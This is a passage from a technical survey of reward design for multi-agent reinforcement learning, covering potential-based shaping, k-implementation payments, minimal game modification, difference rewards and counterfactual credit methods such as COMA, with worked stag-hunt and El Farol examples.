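Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If play goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the last term also vanishes and the total is $-\Phi_i(s_0)$. The starting state is drawn before anyone acts, so the agent's expected total reward $J_i$ changes by the same amount under every joint policy. Both sides of the Nash inequality therefore shift equally, and every equilibrium stays an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved this in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* for games in which every agent sees the state.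 Agents may have different potentials, and some may have none.

The derivation does not depend on what the agents see, because the sum telescopes along the sequence of states the world passes through, whether or not anyone observes them. The result therefore also holds in a POSG, as long as the agents learn nothing from the payments during play. If agents receive payments at every step, a payment based on a hidden state can reveal that state, as the payment of 0.01 did in the L/R example.

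The designer can avoid this leak by basing the potential on something the agent already knows. Devlin and Kudenko suggest using the agent's observations, and *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also argues that shaping preserves Nash equilibria under partial observability. For a lone agent that updates its belief about the state from $b$ to $b'$, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives the form $\gamma\Phi(b') - \Phi(b)$. With several agents, the potential can depend on the agent's own history. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to minus the potential of the first observation, which no policy can influence.

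Shaping can fail at the end of play. If play stops after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T \Phi_i(s_T)$ remains, and the agents' actions affect the final state $s_T$. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this happens whenever training cuts an endless task short, and that maximising the shaped total is then a different problem from maximising the original total. Suppose the stag hunt ends in one of two states, "stag caught" or "no stag", and the designer gives the first a potential of 3 and every other state 0. Without discounting, this adds a bonus of 3 for catching the stag, which changes the game.

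The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every final state. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, shaping normally subtracts each state's potential at the next transition, but no transition follows the final state. If play can end in any state, the designer can set the potential to zero at the last step, whatever the state.

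The designer must also use the agent's own discount factor. If the designer uses $\gamma'$ and the agent uses $\gamma$, the agent is left with an extra

$$(\gamma' - \gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t \Phi_i(s_{t+1}).$$

If the designer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9, the agent in effect receives an extra reward of 0.09 times the potential of each state it enters.

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko) considers potentials that change while the agents learn. The sum of the extra rewards still telescopes if each one compares the new state's potential after the change with the previous state's potential before it. It is less clear how quickly the extra reward can change without destabilizing learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods and describes this relationship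 as unresolved.

Potential-based shaping also relies on fines. If the starting potential is zero, bonuses and fines cancel over the whole game. A designer who cannot impose fines can lower every potential by a constant $c$, which in an endless game adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to each payment. A large enough $c$ makes all payments non-negative, but each agent then receives an extra discounted total of $c$ that does not change its incentives.

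*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that any payments based on state transitions that are not potential-based can change the equilibria for some transition function and original rewards. This result assumes that the agents see the state. Payments that are not potential-based can still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged. In the one-shot stag hunt, for example, paying an agent whenever its partner hunts changes no equilibrium, because the agent's own choice does not affect the payment.

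### Same equilibria, different outcomes

Even when shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, it can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe state, where both agents later get 9, or to a risky one. In the risky state, both get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risk and coordinating on either action.

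The agents used Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Each condition had 100 runs of 100,000 episodes.

Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate in 72% of runs. With potentials of 5 for the start, 10 for the risky state and 15 for successful coordination, they learned to coordinate in every run. When the designer gave the potential of 15 to the state that follows a failure to coordinate, none of the pairs learned to coordinate. They settled on the safe option rather than learning to fail, because failing was still not an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko also tried rewards that were not potential-based, including 30 for entering the failure state.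 Failing was then worth a net 20 after the loss of 10, and the agents learned to fail.

Shaping has this effect because it changes the agents' starting point. Take an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state. The error that drives its first update is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \left[ Q(s',a') + \Phi(s') \right] - \left[ Q(s,a) + \Phi(s) \right],$$

which equals the error of a shaped agent with the original estimates. The two tables therefore change by the same amount after every step and always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Since this difference is the same for all actions in a state, both agents choose alike, provided that they compare actions only by the differences between their estimates. Devlin and Kudenko extended this equivalence from one learner to many. For a single Q-learner that would find the best policy anyway, different initial estimates only affect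 how long it takes. Several learners, by contrast, may end up in a different equilibrium.

Whether shaping can steer agents depends on their learning rule. The simple policy gradient described earlier multiplies each update by the total reward $G_i$ from one complete play. Shaping adds the same amount to $G_i$ in every play that begins in the same state. This amount cancels in the average update, so shaping does not change how such a learner updates on average. Shaping does not affect regret either, because regret is the difference between two totals that shift by the same amount. A designer who knows only that the agents have low regret therefore cannot rely on shaping.

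In the one-shot stag hunt, shaping that satisfies the boundary condition adds the same reward whether an agent hunts or gathers. To change the agents' behaviour there, the designer needs added rewards that depend on their actions.

### Paying for the target only when someone deviates

In *K-Implementation* (2011, first published in 2003), Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a designer who cannot change the rules or fine anyone, but can reliably promise non-negative payments that depend on the agents' actions. They assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action is never worse and sometimes better. The promised payments are a $k$-implementation of a target behaviour if, whenever the agents avoid dominated actions, they produce that behaviour and the designer pays at most $k$ in total.

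Let $z$ be the target, with $z_i$ the part assigned to agent $i$. An agent that does anything other than $z_i$ gets no payment. If it plays $z_i$ while the others play $x_{-i}$, it receives the most it could have gained by switching:

$$F_i(z_i, x_{-i}) = \max_{x_i} \left[ R_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - R_i(z_i, x_{-i}) \right].$$

Following the target is then at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do. If it is never strictly better, an extra payment for following the target when someone else deviates makes it strictly better in those cases. Nothing extra is paid once everyone follows the target.

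In the stag hunt with both hunting as the target, hunting beside a hunter is already the best choice, so the payment there is zero. A lone hunter gets 0 and would have got 2 by gathering, so the designer pays it 2. The payoffs, including the payment, become:

| | Other hunts | Other gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Gather | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |

Hunting is now weakly dominant because it is better than gathering if the partner hunts and equally good if the partner gathers. Once both hunt, the designer pays nothing, but the offer has to stay in place for hunting to remain dominant.

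A smaller payment $c$ to a lone hunter also helps. Hunting then earns at least as much as gathering if the partner hunts with a probability of at least $(2-c)/(3-c)$. This threshold is 2/3 without a payment, 1/2 for $c = 1$ and 0 for $c = 2$. With $c = 2$, hunting earns $q$ more than gathering if the partner hunts with probability $q$. Policy-gradient learners that both start with a positive chance of hunting therefore move towards it, though slowly if that chance is small. The designer still makes payments while they learn. If both agents hunt half the time, exactly one of them hunts in half of the rounds, so the designer pays an average of 1 per round.

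Mutual gathering is still an equilibrium, because a hunter whose partner gathers is indifferent between hunting and gathering. A small extra bonus for hunting removes this tie by making hunting strictly dominant. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a single agent that sees the state, and shows that the designer's result can depend on how the agent breaks ties. With a limited budget, it may be impossible to give the agent a unique best response. The paper proves that a robust solution exists if the designer could get its best result without spending the whole budget when ties are broken in its favour.

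The same approach can select one of several equilibria when the agents disagree about which is best. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose a fast or a slow machine. An agent alone on a machine gets 6 if it is fast and 4 if it is slow. If they share, each gets 3 on the fast machine or 2 on the slow one. The designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast machine, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast machine is now dominant for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, so they use different machines and the designer pays nothing.

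#### Which targets cost nothing

The lowest possible cost of a target is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone:

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \left[ R_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - R_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \right].$$

Every term is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by deviating. If some agent could gain, the designer has to pay it at least the amount it could gain when it plays the target, because promising money for anything else the agent might do would only make deviating more attractive.

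In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent gains 1 by defecting while the other cooperates, so to keep both cooperating, the designer has to add 1 to each agent's reward in every round. The designer had to keep giving the bonus in the L/R example for the same reason.

Fines remove this restriction. A designer who sees each agent's action can threaten to fine any agent that departs from the target. With large enough fines, any choice of one action per agent can be made an equilibrium, and no agent pays a fine as long as all of them follow it.

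These formulas apply only when the designer has a single target in which no agent randomises. Randomised targets cause further difficulties for a designer who sees only the resulting actions. A designer who would accept any of several outcomes faces a harder computation. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given budget is enough for a set of acceptable outcomes, even with two agents. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues show that, for one agent that sees the state, it is NP-hard to find even approximately the smallest reward change that confines the agent to a set of acceptable policies, because the set can contain exponentially many of them.

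### What it costs the designer not to see

To pay only a lone hunter, the designer has to know what both agents did. Suppose that it sees only whether they caught a stag, and pays each agent $b$ for a catch. Hunting now earns $(5+b)q$ on average and gathering still earns $2 + 2q$, so hunting pays off when

$$q \ge \frac{2}{3+b}.$$

The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2 for $b = 1$ and to 1/3 for $b = 3$. For plain gradient steps, $b = 3$ raises the share of starting points that lead to hunting from 2/9 to 7/9. But the threshold never reaches zero, because an agent whose partner always gathers never catches a stag, however large the reward. Mutual gathering therefore remains an equilibrium. The designer also gives the hunters a total of $2b$ in every successful round while the offer stands. Reducing the threshold to 1/10 takes $b = 17$, or 34 per catch, although the catch is worth only 10 to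 the two hunters together.

| What the designer sees | Payment | Threshold | Total paid when both hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2/3 | 0 |
| Whether they caught a stag | 3 to each for a catch | 1/3 | 6 |
| Each agent's own action | 1 for hunting | 1/3 | 2 |
| Each agent's own action | 2 for hunting | 0 | 4 |
| Both actions together | 2 to a lone hunter | 0 | 0 |

In the third and fourth rows, the payment to each agent depends only on that agent's action.

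Fining each agent $b$ for every round without a catch creates the same incentives as paying each agent $b$ for a catch, and the designer pays nothing once both hunt. But the threshold is still $2/(3+b)$, because a designer that sees only the catch cannot tell a lone hunter from two gatherers. The same problem arises whenever the designer can see only the joint result.

#### Signals the designer cannot see

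A designer may see every action and still not know whether an agent is following the target, because the right action can depend on a private observation. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which even an equilibrium cannot be made dominant at any price. An agent receives one of two signals, and the target is action U after the first and D after the second. Against one particular action of the other agent, the payoffs are:

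| | U | D |
|---|---|---|
| After the first signal | 0 | 7 |
| After the second signal | 5 | 4 |

The designer sees the action but not the signal, so its payments, $x$ for U and $y$ for D, must be the same after either signal. U is at least as good as D after the first signal only if $x - y \ge 7$, and D is at least as good as U after the second only if $x - y \le -1$. No payments satisfy both conditions. However, Monderer and Tennenholtz identify a class of auctions with private information in which the designer can support equilibria at no cost.

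The result for equilibria does extend to hidden states if the designer has full feedback, meaning that it sees each agent's complete policy. A POSG with finitely many possible observations and a fixed number of steps is a finite game in which each agent makes one choice, a complete policy. The designer can base its payments on these policies, so it can support any equilibrium in deterministic policies without paying anything when the agents play it.

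With trajectory feedback, this is no longer always possible. One example is a stag hunt, modelled on a game from Zhang and colleagues, that starts with a coin flip. On heads, the first hunter chooses whether to gather or hunt. If it gathers, it gets 2 and the game ends. If it hunts, the second hunter also chooses, and both get 5 if the second hunter hunts and nothing if it gathers. On tails, the second hunter is alone and gets 2 for gathering and nothing for hunting. The second hunter does not know how the coin landed when it chooses.

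It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt. But if the first hunter always gathers, the second chooses only on tails, where hunting earns it 2 less than gathering. To make hunting weakly dominant for the second hunter using only non-negative payments, the designer has to pay it 2 for hunting on tails. The second hunter also hunts on tails in the target equilibrium, so the designer pays an average of 1 per play indefinitely. With full feedback, the designer could limit this payment to cases where the first hunter's policy was to gather.

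### Making the target the only equilibrium

If agents will reliably find an equilibrium, the designer only needs to make the target the sole equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than making it dominant. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, look for the smallest change of rewards that achieves this. Their games have two players with exactly opposed interests, a state that both can see and a fixed number of steps. The target is a Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning the players' policies are in equilibrium from every state and step onwards, including those that play never reaches.

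Unlike a dominant action, a unique equilibrium can involve randomising. Each action that a player uses in the target must then do equally well against the opponent's policy, and every other action must do strictly worse. Uniqueness also requires a certain matrix built from the rewards to be invertible. Rewards that make the target the unique equilibrium exist if and only if, in every state and at every step, both players randomise over the same number of actions and the value the designer wants for the game is compatible with the limits on rewards. A target in which neither player randomises always meets the first condition, because each player uses one action.

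The invertibility condition makes it difficult to find the smallest change to the rewards, so Wu and colleagues first leave it out. This gives a convex problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. They then add to the solution a small random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that has the target as its only equilibrium. This makes the matrix invertible with probability 1 and keeps the change close to the smallest possible. On a laptop, the method took roughly ten seconds for a one-shot game with 512 actions per player.

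One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with two extra actions, fire and water. In its only equilibrium, players choose fire and water a third of the time each and the other three actions a ninth of the time each. Raising the stakes between fire and water from 1 to 3 is enough to make choosing all five actions equally often the only equilibrium.

The cheapest change depends on how the designer counts costs. If changing each entry in the reward table has a one-off cost, the designer wants to change as little as possible. If the designer pays only for outcomes that occur, Wu and colleagues recommend leaving the reward at a non-randomised target unchanged and making the alternatives worse. Where the limits on rewards permit this, it has no ongoing cost, even if the target was not already an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer cannot make the alternatives worse because it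 can only add to rewards.

#### Rewards from a fixed list

A designer may be limited to certain reward values, such as whole coins or a five-point rating. *The Game Changer Problem* deals with one-shot games in which every reward must come from a finite list. In games with any number of players and no restriction on how their interests relate, the designer can make each player's target action strictly dominant if and only if the list contains at least two values. With two, the designer can give every player the higher value for its target action and the lower value for any other action.

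When two players have exactly opposed interests, at least three different reward values are needed, because the first player's reward at the target must be higher than what it would get by deviating and lower than what it would get if its opponent deviated. A target that satisfies these strict inequalities is the only equilibrium.

The algorithm for these two-player games finds the smallest change by trying each allowed value as the reward at the target. For each value tried, it rounds every other entry to the nearest allowed value. If an entry then violates one of the inequalities, the algorithm moves it to the closest allowed value that satisfies them. It keeps the resulting table that differs least from the original. For general games, it runs a similar search separately for each player and each combination of the other players' actions. The result is exact because there is a definite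 gap between neighbouring allowed values. In random games with six actions per player and ten allowed values, the algorithm found changes of the same minimum size as integer programming, a slower general-purpose method.

In the stag hunt, suppose the allowed rewards are the whole numbers from 0 to 5. An agent whose partner hunts already prefers hunting. For hunting to be dominant, it must also earn more than gathering when the partner gathers. One of the smallest changes that achieves this is raising a lone hunter's reward from 0 to 3. Doing so for both agents changes the rewards by 6 in total and leaves the rewards for hunting together the same. But changing only one agent's reward, by 3, is enough to make mutual hunting the only equilibrium, because that agent always hunts and its partner's best reply is to hunt too. *The Game Changer Problem* acknowledges that dominance is sufficient but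 not necessary for a unique equilibrium.

Neither method carries over easily to hidden states. Wu and colleagues work backwards from the last step and treat each state as a small game, whose rewards include the value of everything that follows. If the state is hidden, agents in the same state can have different histories, so the state no longer defines a small game that both agents know they are playing. The designer could instead treat complete policies as the actions of one large game, but if two agents each have about two million policies, as in Garrido-Merchán's three-step example, each agent's reward table has about four trillion entries. The designer would also need full feedback, because otherwise the designer could not tell which entry applied.

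## Giving each agent a private reward derived from a shared goal

A designer who builds the agents can write each agent's whole reward instead of adding to a reward it already has. David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center began to study this case in 1999 under the name "collective intelligence". The designer has a global goal $G$, a function that scores the behaviour of the whole system, and each agent learns separately to maximise a private reward $g_i$. The task is to choose private rewards that lead to a high $G$ without modelling in detail how the agents learn. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) lists communication satellites, power grids and chemical plants among the possible uses.

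When one agent changes its behavior in a way that raises its own private reward, $G$ should rise too. Wolpert and Tumer use the example of rush-hour traffic to show that it is not enough for $G$ to rise with changes that benefit every agent, a condition that holds whenever $G$ is the sum of the private rewards. Each driver wants to arrive quickly, and a change that helped every driver would raise $G$. But drivers don't make such changes together. Each one picks the route that is best for itself, even if this delays everyone else.

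### Factored and learnable rewards

Private rewards are factored if, for every agent $i$, any two of its actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$, and any actions $a_{-i}$ of the others,

$$g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

When private rewards are factored, an agent that raises its own reward also raises the global goal $G$, although it may lower other agents' private rewards. In a Nash equilibrium of these rewards, no agent can raise $G$ by changing only its own action. Two agents might still raise it by changing their actions together, so the equilibrium need not be the best joint behaviour.

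A private reward is learnable to the extent that it depends on the agent's own action rather than on what the others do. For a joint action $a$ and randomly drawn alternatives $a'$, Wolpert and Tumer's measure amounts to

$$\Lambda_i(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - g_i(a)\big|}{\mathbb{E}\,\big|g_i(a_i, a_{-i}') - g_i(a)\big|}.$$

The numerator is how much the reward changes when agent $i$ acts differently (the signal), and the denominator is how much it changes when all the other agents act differently (the noise).

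Giving every agent the global goal as its reward, $g_i = G$, is factored by definition, but this reward becomes harder to learn from as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of 101 agents adds either 0 or 1 to $G$, and all of them still choose at random. An agent's own choice changes $G$ by 1, while the other 100 agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of 5. The agent has to try each action about 200 times before the difference between its two average rewards is twice the standard error. If its reward were only its own contribution, trying each action once would be enough.

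Rewarding each agent for its own contribution is both factored and perfectly learnable in this example, because the contributions don't interact. In general, no reward can be both. Wolpert and Tumer consider two agents that choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $G = x_1 x_2$. A perfectly learnable reward for agent 1 depends on $x_1$ alone. But raising $x_1$ raises $G$ if $x_2$ is positive and lowers it if $x_2$ is negative, so no fixed ranking of agent 1's choices is right in both cases. When a designer has to compromise, Wolpert and Tumer recommend giving more weight to factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that they don't settle on the wrong choices.

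### The difference reward

Subtracting from $G$ any quantity that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action leaves the agent's ranking of its actions unchanged. The reward therefore stays factored, and a well-chosen quantity cancels much of the noise from the other agents. The difference reward subtracts the value $G$ would have had if agent $i$ had taken a fixed default action $c_i$:

$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

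If the default action is to do nothing, $D_i$ measures what the agent contributed. Wolpert and Tumer call it the Wonderful Life Utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. With 101 independent contributors, $D_i$ equals each agent's own contribution.

In the stag hunt, let $G$ be welfare and let gathering be the default. Welfare is 10 if both agents hunt and 4 otherwise, so an agent gets 6 for hunting when the other agent also hunts and 0 in every other case. Hunting is now weakly dominant. Hunting alone is no longer risky because a lone hunter loses 2 and its partner gains 2, which leaves welfare unchanged. Mutual gathering remains an equilibrium, as it does when a lone hunter is paid 2.

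Every default gives a factored reward, but some are much easier to learn from. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested this in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* with agents that each chose three of four music formats. One default was to choose no format, which makes the reward resemble the Groves mechanism, a payment scheme from economics based on each participant's marginal contribution. A default of choosing all four formats outperformed the default of choosing none by a factor of more than 100.

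The Aristocrat Utility replaces the single default with an average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by probabilities $f_i$:

$$A_i(a) = G(a) - \sum_{a_i'} f_i(a_i')\, G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

Under some approximations, this is the most learnable reward of the difference type, but the designer has to calculate $G$ for every action the agent might have taken. Tumer and Wolpert tested it in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* on picking a subset of inaccurate measuring devices whose errors cancel out. Each device had its own agent, which decided whether to include it. The advantage over a simple search grew with the number of devices, up to a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices.

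### The bar experiment

The best-known test of these rewards is a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. A bar is dull when it is empty and unpleasant when it is crowded. In the version of Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ visitors is worth

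$$w(x) = x\,e^{-x/6},$$

which is highest at six visitors. The world reward is the sum over the seven nights. In a second version only one night counts, with seven times the weight.

The agents use a simple form of Q-learning, with one estimate for each night. They pick nights at random but favour those with higher estimates, and the randomness shrinks over time. Wolpert and colleagues compared three private rewards with identical learning settings and averaged the learning curves over 50 runs.

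| Private reward | Attendance needed to compute it | World reward in week 2000, all nights equal | Weeks to converge, all nights equal | Weeks to converge, one night counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Own night | 13.05 | Fewer than about 220 | About 250 |
| Global reward | All seven nights | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Equal division of each night's value | Own night | 3.25 | Never reached the optimum | Never reached the optimum |

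The week-2000 figures come from one typical example.

Since there are four times as many agents as the seven nights can comfortably hold, the best arrangement is for six agents to attend each of six nights and the other 132 to crowd into the seventh. By the formula, this is worth $6 \times 6/e \approx 13.24$.

Under equal division, each visitor gets $w(x)/x = e^{-x/6}$. An agent in the crowd of 132 gets almost nothing but would get 0.31 as the seventh visitor on a quiet night. Agents therefore leave the crowded night until each night has 24 visitors, where the world reward is only about 3.08. When only one night counts, they all want to attend that night, and the crowding ruins it. In both versions, performance under equal division got worse as the agents learned.

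If the default action is to stay away, the difference reward for a visitor to a night with $x$ people is $w(x) - w(x-1)$. An agent in the crowd still gets almost nothing, but joining a quiet night as the seventh visitor would now earn it $w(7) - w(6) \approx -0.03$, so it stays. The six visitors on a quiet night each get $w(6) - w(5) \approx 0.03$ and also have no reason to move, so the best arrangement is an equilibrium.

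The global reward has the same equilibria, and the agents who received it did eventually reach the optimum. They took longer because 167 other agents were also changing that reward. Wolpert and Tumer calculate that the difference reward is more than ten times as learnable as the global reward here. In the version where only one night counts, adding more agents made the global reward steadily less effective but hardly affected the difference reward. The difference reward also needs less communication, because it depends only on how many people came on the agent's own night. The global reward requires someone to collect the whole week's attendance and send the result to everyone.

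### Where the method breaks

To compute a difference reward, the designer has to know $G$ as a function, because the second term of $D_i$ is the value of $G$ in a situation that never occurred. Counting the week's takings would give a bar owner only the first term. If $G$ depends on a hidden state, the designer must also know or estimate that state.

When play lasts several steps, an agent's action also affects later states and the other agents' later actions. The designer can then guarantee that the reward is factored only by substituting default values for everything the agent's choice influenced. The designer has to know what the agent influenced, but doesn't have to predict how events would have unfolded without the agent, because $G$ can be evaluated on a history that could never happen.

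Wolpert and Tumer built a test in which misjudging whom an agent affects can teach it the wrong choice. Each leader has two followers, who always attend the same night as their leader whatever they choose themselves. Let $R_{xyz}$ be the value when the leader attends night $x$ and the followers attend nights $y$ and $z$. With two nights, 0 and 1, suppose $R_{111} = 1$ and $R_{000} = 0$, so the leader should pick night 1. If the designer subtracts the value with all three attendances reset to a default of night 0, the leader gets $R_{111} - R_{000} = 1$ for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. If the designer resets only the leader's attendance, the wrong choice still earns 0, but the right one earns $R_{111} - R_{011}$. The leader therefore learns to pick night 0 whenever $R_{011}$ exceeds 1, even though the combination 011 can never occur.

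The designer can correct such guesses while the system runs. Wolpert and Tumer used a program that found, for each agent, the two others whose attendance correlated most with its own, and treated those two as the agents it influences. In the worst case they constructed, performance deteriorated until they switched the program on in week 500, then quickly rose to the optimum. In other problems, a rough guess is enough from the start. In the bar experiment, the guess left out any effect of an agent's choice on the others' later choices, and the agents still reached the best arrangement.

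The method also assumes that agents have no goals of their own. Wolpert and Tumer say so, contrasting their designer, who has the agents' "entire 'psychology'" at its disposal, with a regulator who must add incentives to existing interests. Suppose the bar's visitors enjoyed their equal shares and received the difference reward on top. An agent in the crowd could then gain $0.31 - 0.03 = 0.28$ in enjoyment by moving to a quiet night, and the best arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. To make it one again, the designer would have to multiply the difference rewards by more than 11. Alternatively, the designer could give each agent an additional $D_i - R_i$, which cancels the original reward $R_i$, but only if it knows $R_i$ and can impose penalties.

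### Learning the counterfactual instead of computing it

Later researchers looked for ways to find the second term of $D_i$ when no formula is available. Moghaddasi (2026) traces several of them in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. In 2007 Tumer and Adrian Agogino ran an air traffic simulator once more for each agent. In 2015 Mitchell Colby and colleagues had each agent learn its own estimate of the team's score. A 2016 method called D++ adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the score changes. It is meant for tasks that need several agents at once, where removing one agent often leaves the score unchanged, as with the lone stag hunter.

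The most influential version is counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed for teams with one shared reward. Like other centralised training methods, it uses a critic's estimates $Q(s,a)$ of future team reward. The trainer updates agent $i$'s policy with the advantage

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_i', a_{-i})).$$

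This has the form of the Aristocrat Utility, with the agent's current policy supplying the weights. Earlier work avoided such weights because the reward then depends on the policy that is learning from it. Foerster and colleagues show that this does no harm with policy gradients. Call the subtracted sum $b$. It is the same for all of agent $i$'s actions, so its average effect on the update is

$$-\,b \sum_{a_i} \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = -\,b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

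With an accurate critic, the average update is the same as with the shared reward, and only the noise changes.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each unit saw only as far as it could shoot. They compared it with an otherwise identical method that subtracted an ordinary estimate of the state's value. With three marines, COMA won 87% of battles and the other method won 83%. The win rates were 81% and 71% with five marines, 82% and 76% with five wraiths, and 47% and 39% with a mixed team. They couldn't compare COMA with the exact difference reward, because StarCraft can't easily be reset to an earlier moment and replayed.

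Moghaddasi made that comparison in November 2026 with a simulated wildfire. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight the fire, and each sees only its surroundings and a coarse summary of the whole fire. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events. To compute an agent's difference reward, the simulator repeats one step without that agent's firefighting and measures how much more burns. The table gives the burn score, which averages burning time over the map, so lower is better.

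| Training signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% |
| Reward for treating cells in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Learned credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The exact difference reward beat each alternative in all eight pairs of matched training runs, even though it counts only what an action saves in the same step and so leaves out any later spread that a firebreak prevents.

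Half of the policies trained with learned credit had stopped changing because of a limit on their action scores. Removing the limit did not help, since these policies still scored 27.3%. Moghaddasi found a more basic problem in four critics whose policies had not stalled. These critics explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's total reward, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, just as they had before training. Credit depends on the results of actions the agents didn't take, while a critic learns from the results of those they did. One action may also make little difference to the total reward in a fire that spreads at random, so a critic can predict the total accurately even when its estimate of that action's effect is badly wrong.

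In some systems, the exact counterfactual takes little computation. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) uses networks in which each action has only a local effect, so constructing the alternative state takes a constant amount of work. In teams of language models, the text written so far can serve as the complete state. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that this lets a trainer go back to any message and run the alternative instead of estimating it. The computation required grows with the length of the exchange and the number of messages, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes of one such method.

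*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to pairs of language models solving mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. This method raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models in the main experiment. Results on other tests were mixed. On a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 57.5% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B. The counterfactual method also used more computation than the shared reward.

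Removing an agent can also put the remaining agents in a situation they have never encountered. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region of an image and another combines their findings into a report. When the trainer deletes one regional finding, the change in the report's score depends partly on how well the combining agent handles the gap. A regional agent can therefore receive little credit for a useful finding if the combining agent compensates well, or too much if the combining agent handles incomplete input badly.

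## Choosing rewards by predicting the resulting equilibrium

A designer who faces agents with interests of their own often has no formula for the right payments, but it can search for them. It picks some payments, predicts how the agents will behave, scores the result and tries again. Let the vector $w$ hold the numbers under the designer's control, such as the toll on each road or the tax rate in each income bracket. Let $N(w)$ be the set of Nash equilibria once the payments $F_i(s,a;w)$ are in place. The designer's problem is

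$$\max_w \; J(w,\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in N(w), \qquad \text{where } J(w,\pi) = G(\pi) - \lambda\, C(w,\pi).$$

As before, $G$ is the score and $C$ is the expected total payment, and $\lambda$ sets how much the designer minds paying. The problem has two levels because the constraint requires every agent to solve its own optimisation problem. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* that the problem is NP-hard in general, and that finding even one Nash equilibrium for a fixed $w$ is hard with two agents.

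Most methods therefore approximate the lower level by simulation:

1. Choose a candidate $w$.
2. Give simulated agents the modified rewards and train them until their policies stop changing.
3. Let them play with these policies and compute the score $J$.
4. Use all the scores so far to choose the next $w$, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inner loop and the rest is the outer loop. Every candidate requires a complete training run. Changing $w$ while the agents are still learning would take less compute, but a low score could then result either from bad payments or from agents that have not yet adapted to them.

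### Tolls and crowds in potential games

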